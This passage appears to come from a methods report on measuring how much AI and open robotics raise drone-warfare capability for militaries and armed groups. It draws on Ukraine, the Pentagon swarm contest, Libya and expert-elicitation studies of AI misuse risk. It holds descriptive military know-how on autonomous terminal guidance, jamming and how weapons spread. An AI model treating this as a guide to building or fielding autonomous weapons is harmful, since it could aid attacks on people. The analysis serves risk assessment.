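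Militarnyi judges that Swarmer's system shows elements of real swarm behaviour, since the drones can divide roles and react to losses, but that it is still used only on a small scale. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, also found clear progress after speaking to the company and reviewing other interviews, though nobody would predict when the change would fully arrive. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a less ambitious cargo system, but reports that one battalion using it doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry gives no group size and no comparison with similar units, so extra drones or better weather could explain part of the increase.

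### The Pentagon's voice-command contest

In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct many kinds of unmanned vehicle. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants the software to turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for the machines (DIU, 2026). Companies that fail a round drop out, and each round is harder than the last. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), earlier Navy events were much simpler, with one using about a dozen boats in basic manoeuvres and another relying on choreographed movements.

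The contest combines the two sources of uplift, a general AI model that interprets the order and robotics software that carries it out. According to Breaking Defense (2026), turning an order into a detailed plan for several different drones will probably be one of the hard parts. People quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not fly the drones or choose targets. An evaluator could estimate the technology's contribution by replacing speech with menus and keeping the rest of the system the same.

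Other AI companies also sought to take part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) names SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal. Google's proposal succeeded, but the company withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Whatever its ethical merits, the withdrawal probably made little difference to what the Pentagon can obtain, because several capable suppliers were still available.

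No performance figures are public yet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports a department announcement of 19 November that the programme had advanced and that results would follow when the contest ends. Measuring uplift would require those results to include the number of vehicles per operator, the time from an order to a correct plan, and the share of orders the software misinterpreted. The same operators would also have to do the same tasks with existing controls for comparison.

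Misunderstood orders deserve particular attention because one mistake can affect the whole fleet. If five drones each have a 60 percent chance of success and fail independently, all five fail about 1 percent of the time. If they succeed or fail together because they depend on one order, they all fail 40 percent of the time. The average is three successes in both cases, so the evaluator should report the spread of results as well as the average.

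Faster commands may also save less time than a demonstration suggests. Suppose an operator spends one minute entering an order through menus and five minutes watching the drones carry it out. If speech cuts the first minute to 20 seconds, the total falls from 6 minutes to 5 minutes 20 seconds. The operator gives orders three times as fast but can manage only about 12 percent more missions.

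## Using evidence from wars and armed groups

A trial can show whether people succeed with an advance they have been given, but not whether an army or an armed group would choose it, pay for it and keep using it once the enemy responds. Wars provide evidence of which advances people adopted, who adopted them, how long after publication, and what they used before. But nobody assigns drones at random in a war, and most people who report results have a product to sell or a side to support.

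### Tracing a function back to its source

An evaluator can start from something that a weapon in use already does, such as staying on a chosen target after losing its radio link, and work backwards:

1. Check that the weapon really has the function, from wreckage, recovered software or observed flights.
2. Find where the function came from, which may be papers, patents, open software, civilian products or the maker's own engineers.
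3. Date each stage: publication, first demonstration as a weapon, first use in combat and large-scale use.
4. Ask what the same people would have used without the advance.

The last step supplies the baseline for measuring uplift. An evaluator who skips it can tell that a weapon uses an advance, but not whether the advance provided uplift.

In late 2026, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news site AIN published a trace of this kind for Russian long-range weapons. In 2022, a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology spoke publicly about drone cameras, real-time image processing and navigation without satellites. His name later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment and guiding aircraft. In 2023, a founder of a Russian drone company told the defence ministry about talks with an AI team over guidance for small drones.

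The dates make it plausible that the research led to the weapon, although a name on a patent does not prove that a particular drone uses the patented method. The investigators also point out that the basic idea is old. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Newer software made this cheaper, smaller and easier to move between machines. The uplift from the recent research is therefore the lower cost of image matching, which matters a great deal to someone building thousands of drones but much less to someone building a few cruise missiles.

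Working backwards from captured weapons finds only the advances that somebody adopted. If eight of ten captured drones contain open software, the evaluator still doesn't know how likely a new release is to end up in a drone, because thousands of other releases may never have been used in one. Estimating that likelihood requires working forwards from the research. The evaluator could pick 200 navigation papers from 2018 and look for each one's methods in later weapons. If four turned up, the adoption rate would be at least 2 percent, because the search would miss secret use.

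### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Terminal guidance is the best-documented case. The main study is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. Together with reports from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, and The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), it gives an approximate timeline:

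| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The American company Skydio develops object tracking for consumer drones, at first to film athletes |
| March 2024 | Ukrainian forces demonstrate drones with machine vision |
| June 2024 | Russian developers present a light attack drone that homes in on its target |
| 2024 | Ukraine starts buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones |
| May 2025 | Russian developers announce serial production |
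| End of 2025 | One Ukrainian company has supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules |

Skydio's software shows that a small drone could follow a moving object about ten years before terminal guidance became common in this war, although the Ukrainian modules are not derived from it. The delay had little to do with waiting for research to be published. The New York Times describes how Nazar Bigun, a physicist who led software engineers at a German start-up before the invasion, organised volunteers to build piloted drones. He turned to terminal guidance when pilots told him that jammers and other defences were lowering their success rates, and he co-founded a company to develop it in 2024. The engineers built the function largely from existing technology after the need for it arose.

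The 14 months between Ukraine's demonstration and Russia's serial production probably do not show how long a rival needs to copy an advance. Russian companies had been discussing such guidance since 2023, and the Russian developers presented their drone only three months after the Ukrainian demonstration, so the two countries were more likely working in parallel. Interviewees told CSIS that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks and that encrypted software takes much longer.

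According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own data from the front. Ukraine's record would therefore overstate what a group with the same models but no such data could do. Researchers also can't separate the contributions of the models and the data, because nobody fielded the models without the data for comparison.

### Who counted the hits

The figure people usually quote from Bondar's study is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The study summarises this as making strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, but that multiple fits only the top of the baseline range. An increase from 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent is a factor of 3.5 to 4, while an increase from 10 percent is a factor of seven or eight.

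The same study contains a second baseline. Frontline operators reported success rates of 10 to 15 percent for most missions with small, cheap drones, and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots.

| Baseline | Without guidance | With guidance | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone missions in general | 10–20% | 70–80% | 50–70 points | 3.5–8 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 70–80% | 20–50 points | 1.4–2.7 |

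The second row assumes that skilled pilots would also reach 70 to 80 percent with guidance, which the study does not establish. The row matters because the first guided drones were scarce. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones built that year. Commanders probably gave them to their best crews. If so, comparing those crews with the average pilot would attribute some of the effect of the crews' skill to the software.

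CSIS supports the figures by saying that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them. Agreement among informed people is evidence, but some of them make the equipment, and they may all have been repeating a number already in circulation. CSIS also reports that one or two guided drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form, not separate confirmation, since a success rate of 11 or 12 percent means eight or nine drones per success on average.

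The phrase "target engagement success rate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the share of launches that hit or the share of guided attempts that hit. A pilot turns on terminal guidance after the drone has reached the area and the target is in view, so the second measure leaves out drones lost on the way. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones, loses 40 on the way, locks on to a target with the other 60 and hits with 45. The success rate is 45 percent of launches but 75 percent of guided attempts. Hitting a tank also might not destroy it, because Bondar's interviewees expected guided drones to land within a "reasonable" distance of a vehicle, not at a particular point on it.

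Other sources don't settle how accurate AI-enhanced weapons are. DroneXL (2026) reports a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, but the figure comes from a sales pamphlet. Technicians in a Ukrainian brigade, who had less to gain from what they said, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts can be right if the pamphlet describes chosen targets or heavy jamming and the technicians were thinking of good pilots with a clear signal.

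Reporters from the same newspaper also watched an unarmed drone in western Ukraine repeatedly chase a car by itself during a half-hour test. The driver could not escape it. The test is good evidence that the drone can pursue a vehicle autonomously, but it provides almost no evidence about the hit rate in combat because it took place in daylight, with a single slow car and no obstacles.

Bigun's company kept a list of early hits, but nobody seems to keep a public list of misses. Reporting successes more often than failures can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. If units report 80 percent of their hits and 10 percent of their misses, a true success rate of 30 percent will look like 77 percent.

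Terminal guidance probably helps a good deal under jamming, because there is a clear reason to expect it to and several kinds of witness say it does. The size of the gain is much less certain. An evaluator could reasonably use the gain of 50 to 70 points as the top of a range for average crews, but should adjust it before applying it to other actors.

### How jamming changes the figure

The quoted success rates don't come with a level of jamming, and the uplift from guidance depends heavily on it. In an invented example, switching from a piloted drone to a guided one raises the success rate from 40 to 50 percent with a clear signal and from 5 to 45 percent under jamming.

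| Share of flights under jamming | Piloted | Guided | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |
| Half | 22.5% | 47.5% | 25 points | 2.1 |
| All | 5% | 45% | 40 points | 9 |

The software is the same in every row. Ukraine is one of the most heavily jammed places in the world, so a figure measured there will usually overstate what terminal guidance would add for someone whose opponent has no jammers.

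The New York Times describes an attack near the Russian border in which jammers stopped two piloted drones before a Bumblebee hit the building they had been aiming for. This is close to the comparison an evaluator would want, because the target was the same and the jamming was presumably similar. But if piloted drones succeed 15 percent of the time, two in a row will fail 72 percent of the time, so the two failures are weak evidence about how well piloted drones work. It was also not known whether the hit had harmed the soldiers inside.

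Some units get new equipment months before others, and comparing the two could provide better evidence. Suppose two groups of similar units both succeed 20 percent of the time, and one group then receives guided drones. If that group's success rate rises to 50 percent while the other's rises to 30 percent because jamming has eased, the guided drones account for 20 points of the 30-point improvement. Ukraine's army may well have the records for such a comparison.

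### What they would have used instead

Drones guided through a fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, because they have no radio link to disrupt, and a person flies them all the way. Vivdych (2026, *20% to 70%*) reports that they now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

This changes the baseline for terminal guidance. In 2024, most crews without guidance software flew ordinary radio-controlled drones. In 2026, a National Guard crew without it would probably use a cable-controlled drone, so the same software may now add much less.

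The shift to cables is also evidence about preferences. Soldiers whose lives depend on the result, and who have at least some access to both cable drones and guidance modules, have mostly chosen cable drones, which have no autonomy. This doesn't show that cable drones hit more often, because price and supply also affect the choice, and the evidence comes from one force, not the whole army. An evaluator who looked only at the growth in guidance modules would have missed the larger shift to cables.

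Terminal guidance may provide more uplift by shortening training than by improving accuracy. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to pilot used to take many hours of flying. This helps an army short of pilots and would help an inexperienced group even more. However, the uplift is in using a weapon that someone else has designed, and building one remains as difficult as before.

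### From holding a target to choosing one

For most of the war in Ukraine, people chose the targets. In December 2025, The New York Times wrote that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission, and that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most wounds. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with the National Guard similarly described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and assisted navigation.

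That account needed revising within months. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts concluded that an operator had sent the drone towards the station, where it picked its own final target. If so, the drone fits the common definition of an autonomous weapon fairly well, since nobody selected its specific target.

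The experts report that the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator and sent no radio signals. This makes it very unlikely that a person was steering, but the same would be true of a drone flying to preset coordinates. The software is stronger evidence. It was not encrypted, and the experts say it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. Only Ukrainian specialists are known to have examined it. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from these attacks, but their article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

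The deaths are not evidence that the targeting worked. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), also relaying the Times, reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target. Some of the other drones did not explode at all. An evaluator would therefore be wrong to record the attack as a successful autonomous strike just because people died.

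It is harder to say how common such drones are. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported widespread use three days before the attack, whereas Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing the drones there since May. Both descriptions could fit a few dozen drones. Ukraine has also been testing target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still reported that the technology could not fully replace an operator.

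Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, about three years after development began. The Financial Times reported the same week that Russia was increasingly using AI target detection against the city to get around jamming. Full autonomy still seems to be rare as a share of all drone attacks, although no public count gives that share. Because it is now in use, any description of it as "rarely used" needs to include a date.

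These attacks also show how much uplift depends on which targets the attacker will accept. Analysts and officials told the Financial Times that a drone whose signals have been jammed might hit any building. That is a failure for an army trying to avoid civilians, but an attacker who does not care which building is hit needs much less accurate recognition and so gets more uplift from the same imperfect software. Kryzhanivska cites some analysts who think Russia is flying by day partly to train and calibrate its systems. If so, results from these weeks would understate what the drones can do later.

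### Open flight software

Betaflight is free software that keeps a small drone stable while a person flies it. Hobbyists developed it starting in 2015, largely for racing and acrobatics, and Righetti and Boulanin cite it as common in Ukrainian attack drones. ArduPilot, an older free program, can also fly a drone along a planned route. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that it was building on ArduPilot as it worked towards full autonomy. ROS, a free set of tools for programming robots, has a military offshoot called ROS-M.

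The first three steps of the trace are easy here because the code is public and its revisions are dated. Hobbyists had been using Betaflight for about seven years before Ukraine began to build attack drones in large numbers. Betaflight provides flight control, not autonomy, so finding it in a drone does not show who or what chose the target.

The fourth step gives different answers for Betaflight and for free flight software as a whole. If Betaflight had never existed, manufacturers could have used another free program or a commercial controller, and would probably have lost weeks or months. If no free flight software had existed, each workshop would have had to buy or write its own. A state could have managed that, but the volunteers whom Bigun organised in 2023, who eventually made 200 drones a month, might not have started. Free flight software as a whole therefore probably gave small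 Ukrainian teams a lot of uplift.

Betaflight provides about the best evidence there is for uplift from open robotics, but it had been free for years and had good documentation and a large community of users. A newly published research program has none of these advantages. Betaflight was unusually successful, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a typical open release.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

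In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had attacked retreating forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. The panel named the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News stories soon called this the first time a machine had hunted people by itself.

The panel did not write that an autonomous attack killed anyone, and it published no flight records or software showing how the drones operated that day. The manufacturer's chief executive said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target without an operator's command. He had a commercial reason to say so, although the company's earlier advertising had stressed how much the drone could do on its own. From this evidence alone, an evaluator can record that the weapon may have had an autonomous mode, but not that anyone used it.

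The well-known dispute over whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya is of limited use for measuring uplift. A Turkish defence company built the drone, and Turkey supported the side that used it. Even proof of an autonomous attack would have shown what a Libyan force could get from an ally, but very little about what it could have built from published research.

### What armed groups have flown

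Published research might matter most for armed groups, since they have no laboratories of their own. So far, they have mainly used cheap remote control.

| Group | What it has used | Known autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, from about 2016 | Shop-bought and home-made drones, with pilots watching by video | None of significance |
| Attackers of Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria, 2018 | Home-made aircraft on preset routes | Route-following only |
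| Mexican cartels | Commercial and racing-type drones | None established |
| Resistance groups in Myanmar | Commercial and home-made drones | None established |
| The Rapid Support Forces in Sudan | Small drones, and larger ones from abroad | Route-following at most |
| Jihadist groups in the Sahel | Modified commercial drones | None established |

The Islamic State also used free software to plan and monitor drone flights, according to Righetti and Boulanin. That is uplift from open robotics, but a person still found the target and decided when to attack.

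The Khmeimim attack in January 2018 came closest to autonomy. Russia's defence ministry said that 13 drones had flown at the air base and a nearby naval base using preset satellite coordinates, and that its forces had shot down seven and taken control of six. The drones navigated by themselves, but the attackers had chosen the fixed targets beforehand. For years, hobbyists had been able to buy autopilots that navigate this way.

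The ministry also claimed that the attackers must have had help from a technically advanced country. An evaluator should treat this claim with caution, because a raid on a major base is more embarrassing if amateurs did it without a foreign state's help. Still, the estimate depends heavily on whether the claim is true. If it is, the attack is weak evidence of what a group can do alone. Otherwise, a group with few resources combined civilian products into a coordinated but unsuccessful long-distance attack.

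The same problem arises in Sudan. By 2025, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, were hitting targets hundreds of kilometres away, including Port Sudan. Investigators have linked the group's more advanced drones to foreign suppliers. Tracing these drones leads to a factory and a smuggling route. Even if open research had disappeared, the group's long-range attacks might have been much the same.

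In Myanmar, resistance groups used cheap drones effectively against the army after the 2021 coup. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, and the groups lost much of their advantage. Jamming now gives them the same reason to want autonomy that Ukrainian pilots had in 2023. Cartels and the Sahel groups mostly face opponents with fewer jammers, and autonomy offers them little as long as their piloted drones get through.

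The absence of autonomy in these six cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the six cases were a random sample of armed groups with drones, up to 39 percent of such groups could be using some autonomy, at the 95 percent confidence level. They are not a random sample, and nobody recovers and examines most of the drones these groups fly. A drone that kept itself on target during the last few seconds of flight would also look much like one with a good pilot.

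### Money, organisation and the speed of adoption

Well before the war in Ukraine, political scientists disagreed about how quickly military technology spreads. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major organisational change, so few countries have them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older groups with settled methods were less likely to adopt it than newer ones.

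Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubted that drones would spread easily. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that advanced drones need an industry able to design and build them, and a support system of communications, intelligence and trained staff. By contrast, Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in *Power to the People* (2020) that violent groups quickly adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and openly sold, as they did with dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle.

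The record supports Cronin on piloted drones. The Islamic State was using armed ones about three years after easy-to-fly camera drones became popular, and groups on several continents have since done the same. Gilli and Gilli's argument has held up better for the larger, more capable aircraft they were writing about. An operator of Ukraine's long-range drones told CSIS that for each mission he received a 15-to-20-page plan prepared by analysts and intelligence officers, and a group that obtained the same drone would not get that staff with it.

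Terminal guidance falls between the two. Developing it took companies, investors, government money and constant reports from the front. Skydio already had good tracking software and plenty of engineers, but its older drones performed badly under Russian jamming, and its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a better one. Another company said that fitting its ready-made kit to a new type of drone could take several weeks to a month. The bottleneck seems to have been reliability in the field rather than the published algorithm. A group without the many test flights that a war provides would take longer to achieve that reliability, which is the main reason not to apply Ukrainian results to a peacetime group.

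Once a company has done that work, Horowitz's two conditions become much easier to meet. The user buys a finished module and trains for a day. The organisation hardly has to change, because the pilot still flies most of the route. His theory would predict that terminal guidance spreads quickly among those who can buy it. This fits the growth from a first order of 10,000 drones in 2024 to more than 50,000 modules from one company by the end of 2025. Total use was still small compared with Ukraine's output of piloted drones. If terminal guidance raises the success rate by 60 percentage points on half a percent of missions, the average success rate of the whole force rises by only 0.3 points.

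Armed groups may still move beyond remote control. Terminal guidance appeared on the battlefield in quantity in 2024 and 2025. If armed groups take three years to adopt it, as the Islamic State did with camera drones, they would have it in about 2027 or 2028. That forecast rests on a single case, and jamming could lead groups to adopt terminal guidance sooner. The first groups to get it will probably get it as a finished product, by buying it, capturing it or receiving it from a friendly government. Restricting new navigation papers would change almost nothing for them, and an evaluator would learn more by tracking sales of guidance modules than by tracking published research.

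## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Trials, tests of AI models, benchmarks and studies of wars measure different things, so averaging a success rate in a simulator with a hit rate under jamming would make no sense. The evaluator has to choose one quantity to estimate, such as the relative uplift for armed groups attempting a defined task in the field, and work out how each piece of evidence bears on it.

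### What each kind of evidence can bound

| Evidence | What it can bound | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with people | The gain for those participants, on that task, with that version of the tool | The gain in the field or for other actors |
| Test of an AI model alone | The least the model can do on that task | The baseline, and how many people could use the model |
| Robotics benchmark | The gain from a method under fixed conditions | Whether that step is anyone's bottleneck |
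| Case from a war or an armed group | What at least one actor has managed | The success rate, and what the actor would have done otherwise |

Of these kinds of evidence, only a trial compares similar people with and without the advance. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one combination of tool, users and setting. The top of a trial's confidence interval is therefore an upper bound only on the gain in that trial. A test of a model alone gives a lower bound but no upper bound, because someone may later find a better setup.

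Case evidence is hard to use for estimating uplift. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of catastrophic AI misuse. The participants pointed out that incident reports often leave out which tools the attacker used, so it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from the person's. The paper adds that attacks without AI help will become harder to find as people use AI for more of their work. Recruiting people for a trial may then be the only way to measure what they can do without AI.

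An evaluator should also avoid counting evidence twice. If a trial finds a doubling and an expert who has read the trial then estimates a doubling, the two results are still one piece of evidence.

### From a proxy task to the real outcome

In a hypothetical trial, hobbyists try to make a drone inspect a building by itself. Those with a new AI assistant succeed twice as often as those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.6 for the ratio. The evaluator wants to know the ratio for hobbyists working alone on a harder task in the field, but no one can test this directly.

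The natural logarithm of the ratio is easiest to work with, because multiplying ratios means adding their logarithms. A ratio of 1 becomes 0, a doubling becomes 0.69 and a halving becomes −0.69. The trial's interval runs from 0.10 to 1.28 on this scale, a width of 1.18. A 95 percent interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 1.18 / 3.92, or 0.30.

The evaluator then lists the ways in which the field differs from the trial and judges how much each would change the result:

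| Difference | Judged change in the log ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The field is less predictable than the test site | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| The trial supplied working drones and replaced broken ones | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| The assistant has improved since the trial | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Total | −0.35 | 0.50 |

Wartime records inform the first row, and tests of the old and new assistants working alone inform the third. The changes add up directly. If the three judgements are independent, the squares of their standard deviations also add up, which gives a total of about 0.50.

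The last step is to combine the trial with the total adjustment:

- median: 0.69 − 0.35 = 0.34, which is a ratio of about 1.4
- standard deviation: √(0.30² + 0.50²) = 0.58
- 95 percent range: 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.58, or −0.80 to 1.48, which is a ratio of 0.45 to 4.4.

A doubling is 0.60 standard deviations above the median, so the chance that the uplift ratio exceeds two is about 27 percent. The chance that it is below one, meaning the assistant makes people less successful, is 28 percent. That could happen if the assistant gives bad advice, but people can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. An evaluator who finds ratios below one unbelievable could count them all as exactly one, which leaves the chance of exceeding two at 27 percent. Deleting them and rescaling the rest would raise it to 38 percent. Few readers would notice this choice, but the headline figure can depend on it.

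The judged adjustment accounts for about three-quarters of the uncertainty (0.25 of the total variance of 0.34), and the trial accounts for the rest.

| Change to the example | 95 percent range for the ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 to 4.4 |
| Four times as many people in the trial | 0.51 to 3.9 |
| A trial with no error at all | 0.53 to 3.8 |
| Half the uncertainty in the judged adjustment | 0.66 to 3.0 |

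Even a perfect trial would hardly narrow the range. The evaluator would learn more by running some of the participants' programs at an unfamiliar site and counting how many still worked.

The three judgements may not be independent, since an evaluator who is too pessimistic about one could be too pessimistic about all of them. If they were perfectly correlated, the total standard deviation would be 0.85 and the range would widen to 0.24–8.2. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current risk models assume no such correlations, though Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified.

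Subtracting a fixed 0.35 also gives an odd result when the trial finds a ratio of one. The estimate becomes 0.70, which implies that an assistant that was useless in the trial would hinder its users in the field. Halving the log ratio gives the same median of 1.4 in this example but leaves a ratio of one unchanged, so it is probably the better rule when the evaluator expects a gain to shrink.

There is little evidence about how much gains measured in trials shrink outside the laboratory. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected a fivefold laboratory gain to raise the risk of a major outbreak by a factor of about 2.3, or about half of the gain on the log scale. But this is only a forecast, and the outbreak figure includes laboratory accidents, which novices' skills would hardly affect. Hong and colleagues' pooled laboratory result does not settle the question either, because its range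 of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task applies to other laboratory tasks, not to outcomes outside the laboratory.

### One estimate for each actor class

The evaluator now needs a baseline for each actor class, including piloted drones and any other substitutes. Absolute uplift is the baseline multiplied by the ratio minus one. In the same invented example:

| Actor class | Baseline | Relative uplift (95% range) | Absolute uplift (95% range) |
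|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists working alone | 5% | 1.4 (0.45 to 4.4) | 2 points (−3 to 17) |
| Armed groups | 10% | 1.2 (0.27 to 5.4) | 2 points (−7 to 44) |
| Major militaries | 80% | 1.01 (1 to 1.05) | 1 point (0 to 4) |

The range for armed groups is wider because the trial's participants were hobbyists. The evaluator therefore subtracts 0.5 instead of 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The trial can't be used to estimate uplift for the militaries. They already succeed 80 percent of the time, so their ratio can't exceed 1.25. The evaluator instead asks experts what fraction of the remaining failures the assistant would prevent. If they say between none and a fifth, absolute uplift is between zero and four percentage points.

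The table treats the baselines as known, but they rarely are. An evaluator can account for this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a baseline and a ratio from their ranges, calculates the uplift each time and reports the spread of results. In their paper on risk-modelling methods, Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. Mixing answers from different experts would hide the fact that some of them expect every step to go badly.

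### Structured expert elicitation

A figure such as −0.35 is weak if it comes from one evaluator. Structured expert elicitation is a way of collecting such judgements from several people while limiting how much they simply copy each other. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Murray and colleagues use a newer version called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate):

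1. Each expert studies the same evidence and makes an estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. The experts compare and discuss their estimates.
3. Each expert revises their own estimate.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. In the discussion, they share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to agree at the end.

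The question put to experts has to be specific, or each expert will imagine a different group. For example, experts could estimate how many of 100 groups, each with two amateur programmers, would complete a defined task within a year, first without the program and then with it.

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator combines the experts' answers. If five experts put a probability at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 percent, the median is 5 percent but the mean is almost 14 percent. The evaluator should choose between them before seeing the answers, or report both.

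Organisers can also score experts on questions with known answers. Suppose an expert gives 90 percent ranges for the success rates of 20 drone tests whose results are not yet public. About 18 of the ranges should contain the true figure. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident, and the organisers can widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight. Parry and colleagues scored their 77 forecasters on 12 such questions. The best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. However, skill at predicting drone tests may not carry over to predicting what an armed group will do.

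### What recent elicitations found

The first attempts to apply elicitation to AI risk concerned cyberattacks and biology, and none of the published studies described here covers robotics.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online workshop with experts on a single step of a cyberattack. They told the experts that a criminal group had a 25 percent chance of creating working malicious software without AI. The experts then saw five tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and, for each one, estimated the group's chance if that task were the hardest its AI could solve. Their answers implied that the models of the time would raise the chance to 30 to 35 percent, a relative uplift of about 1.2 to 1.4. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40 to 65 percent, an uplift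 of about 1.6 to 2.6.

These figures come from very few people. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the questions. Opinions also differed widely, so the study is better evidence that the method is workable than that the figures are right.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They made two rounds of estimates for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. In each round, which took weeks or months, each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability.

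The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew that others disagreed. The correlation varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted for disagreement. One seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third as large.

The same study asked an AI model to play five different experts. For probabilities, the AI panel's answers were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its answers were up to 70 percent lower, and the two panels' estimates of the rise in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Multiplying factors together can easily produce a gap this large. If one panel's figures are 70 percent lower for just two factors, its total is about one-eleventh of the other's.

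AI panels are attractive because they are fast. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, note that a three-round study with people usually takes three to four months. They tested AI panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other agents. The predictions of two leading 2025 models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about five percentage points on average. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

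Filling a gap in a table of similar results is much easier than judging how a trial result will carry over to the field. On one benchmark, AI panels made their largest errors when an agent outperformed every agent they had seen, and that situation is closer to the uplift problem. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI models to estimate the danger from AI models. AI panels are probably most useful for finding badly worded questions and showing which assumptions matter. Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement between AI panels and human experts to an ambiguous question, and the panels gave consistent answers once the wording was clear.

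### The case against a single number

A figure such as 1.4 looks like a measurement even when it is mostly judgement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. The gap narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group.

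Adding detail to a model can make its estimates less reliable. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that complex models were worthwhile when the data were so poor, because small changes in weakly supported assumptions can greatly change the results.

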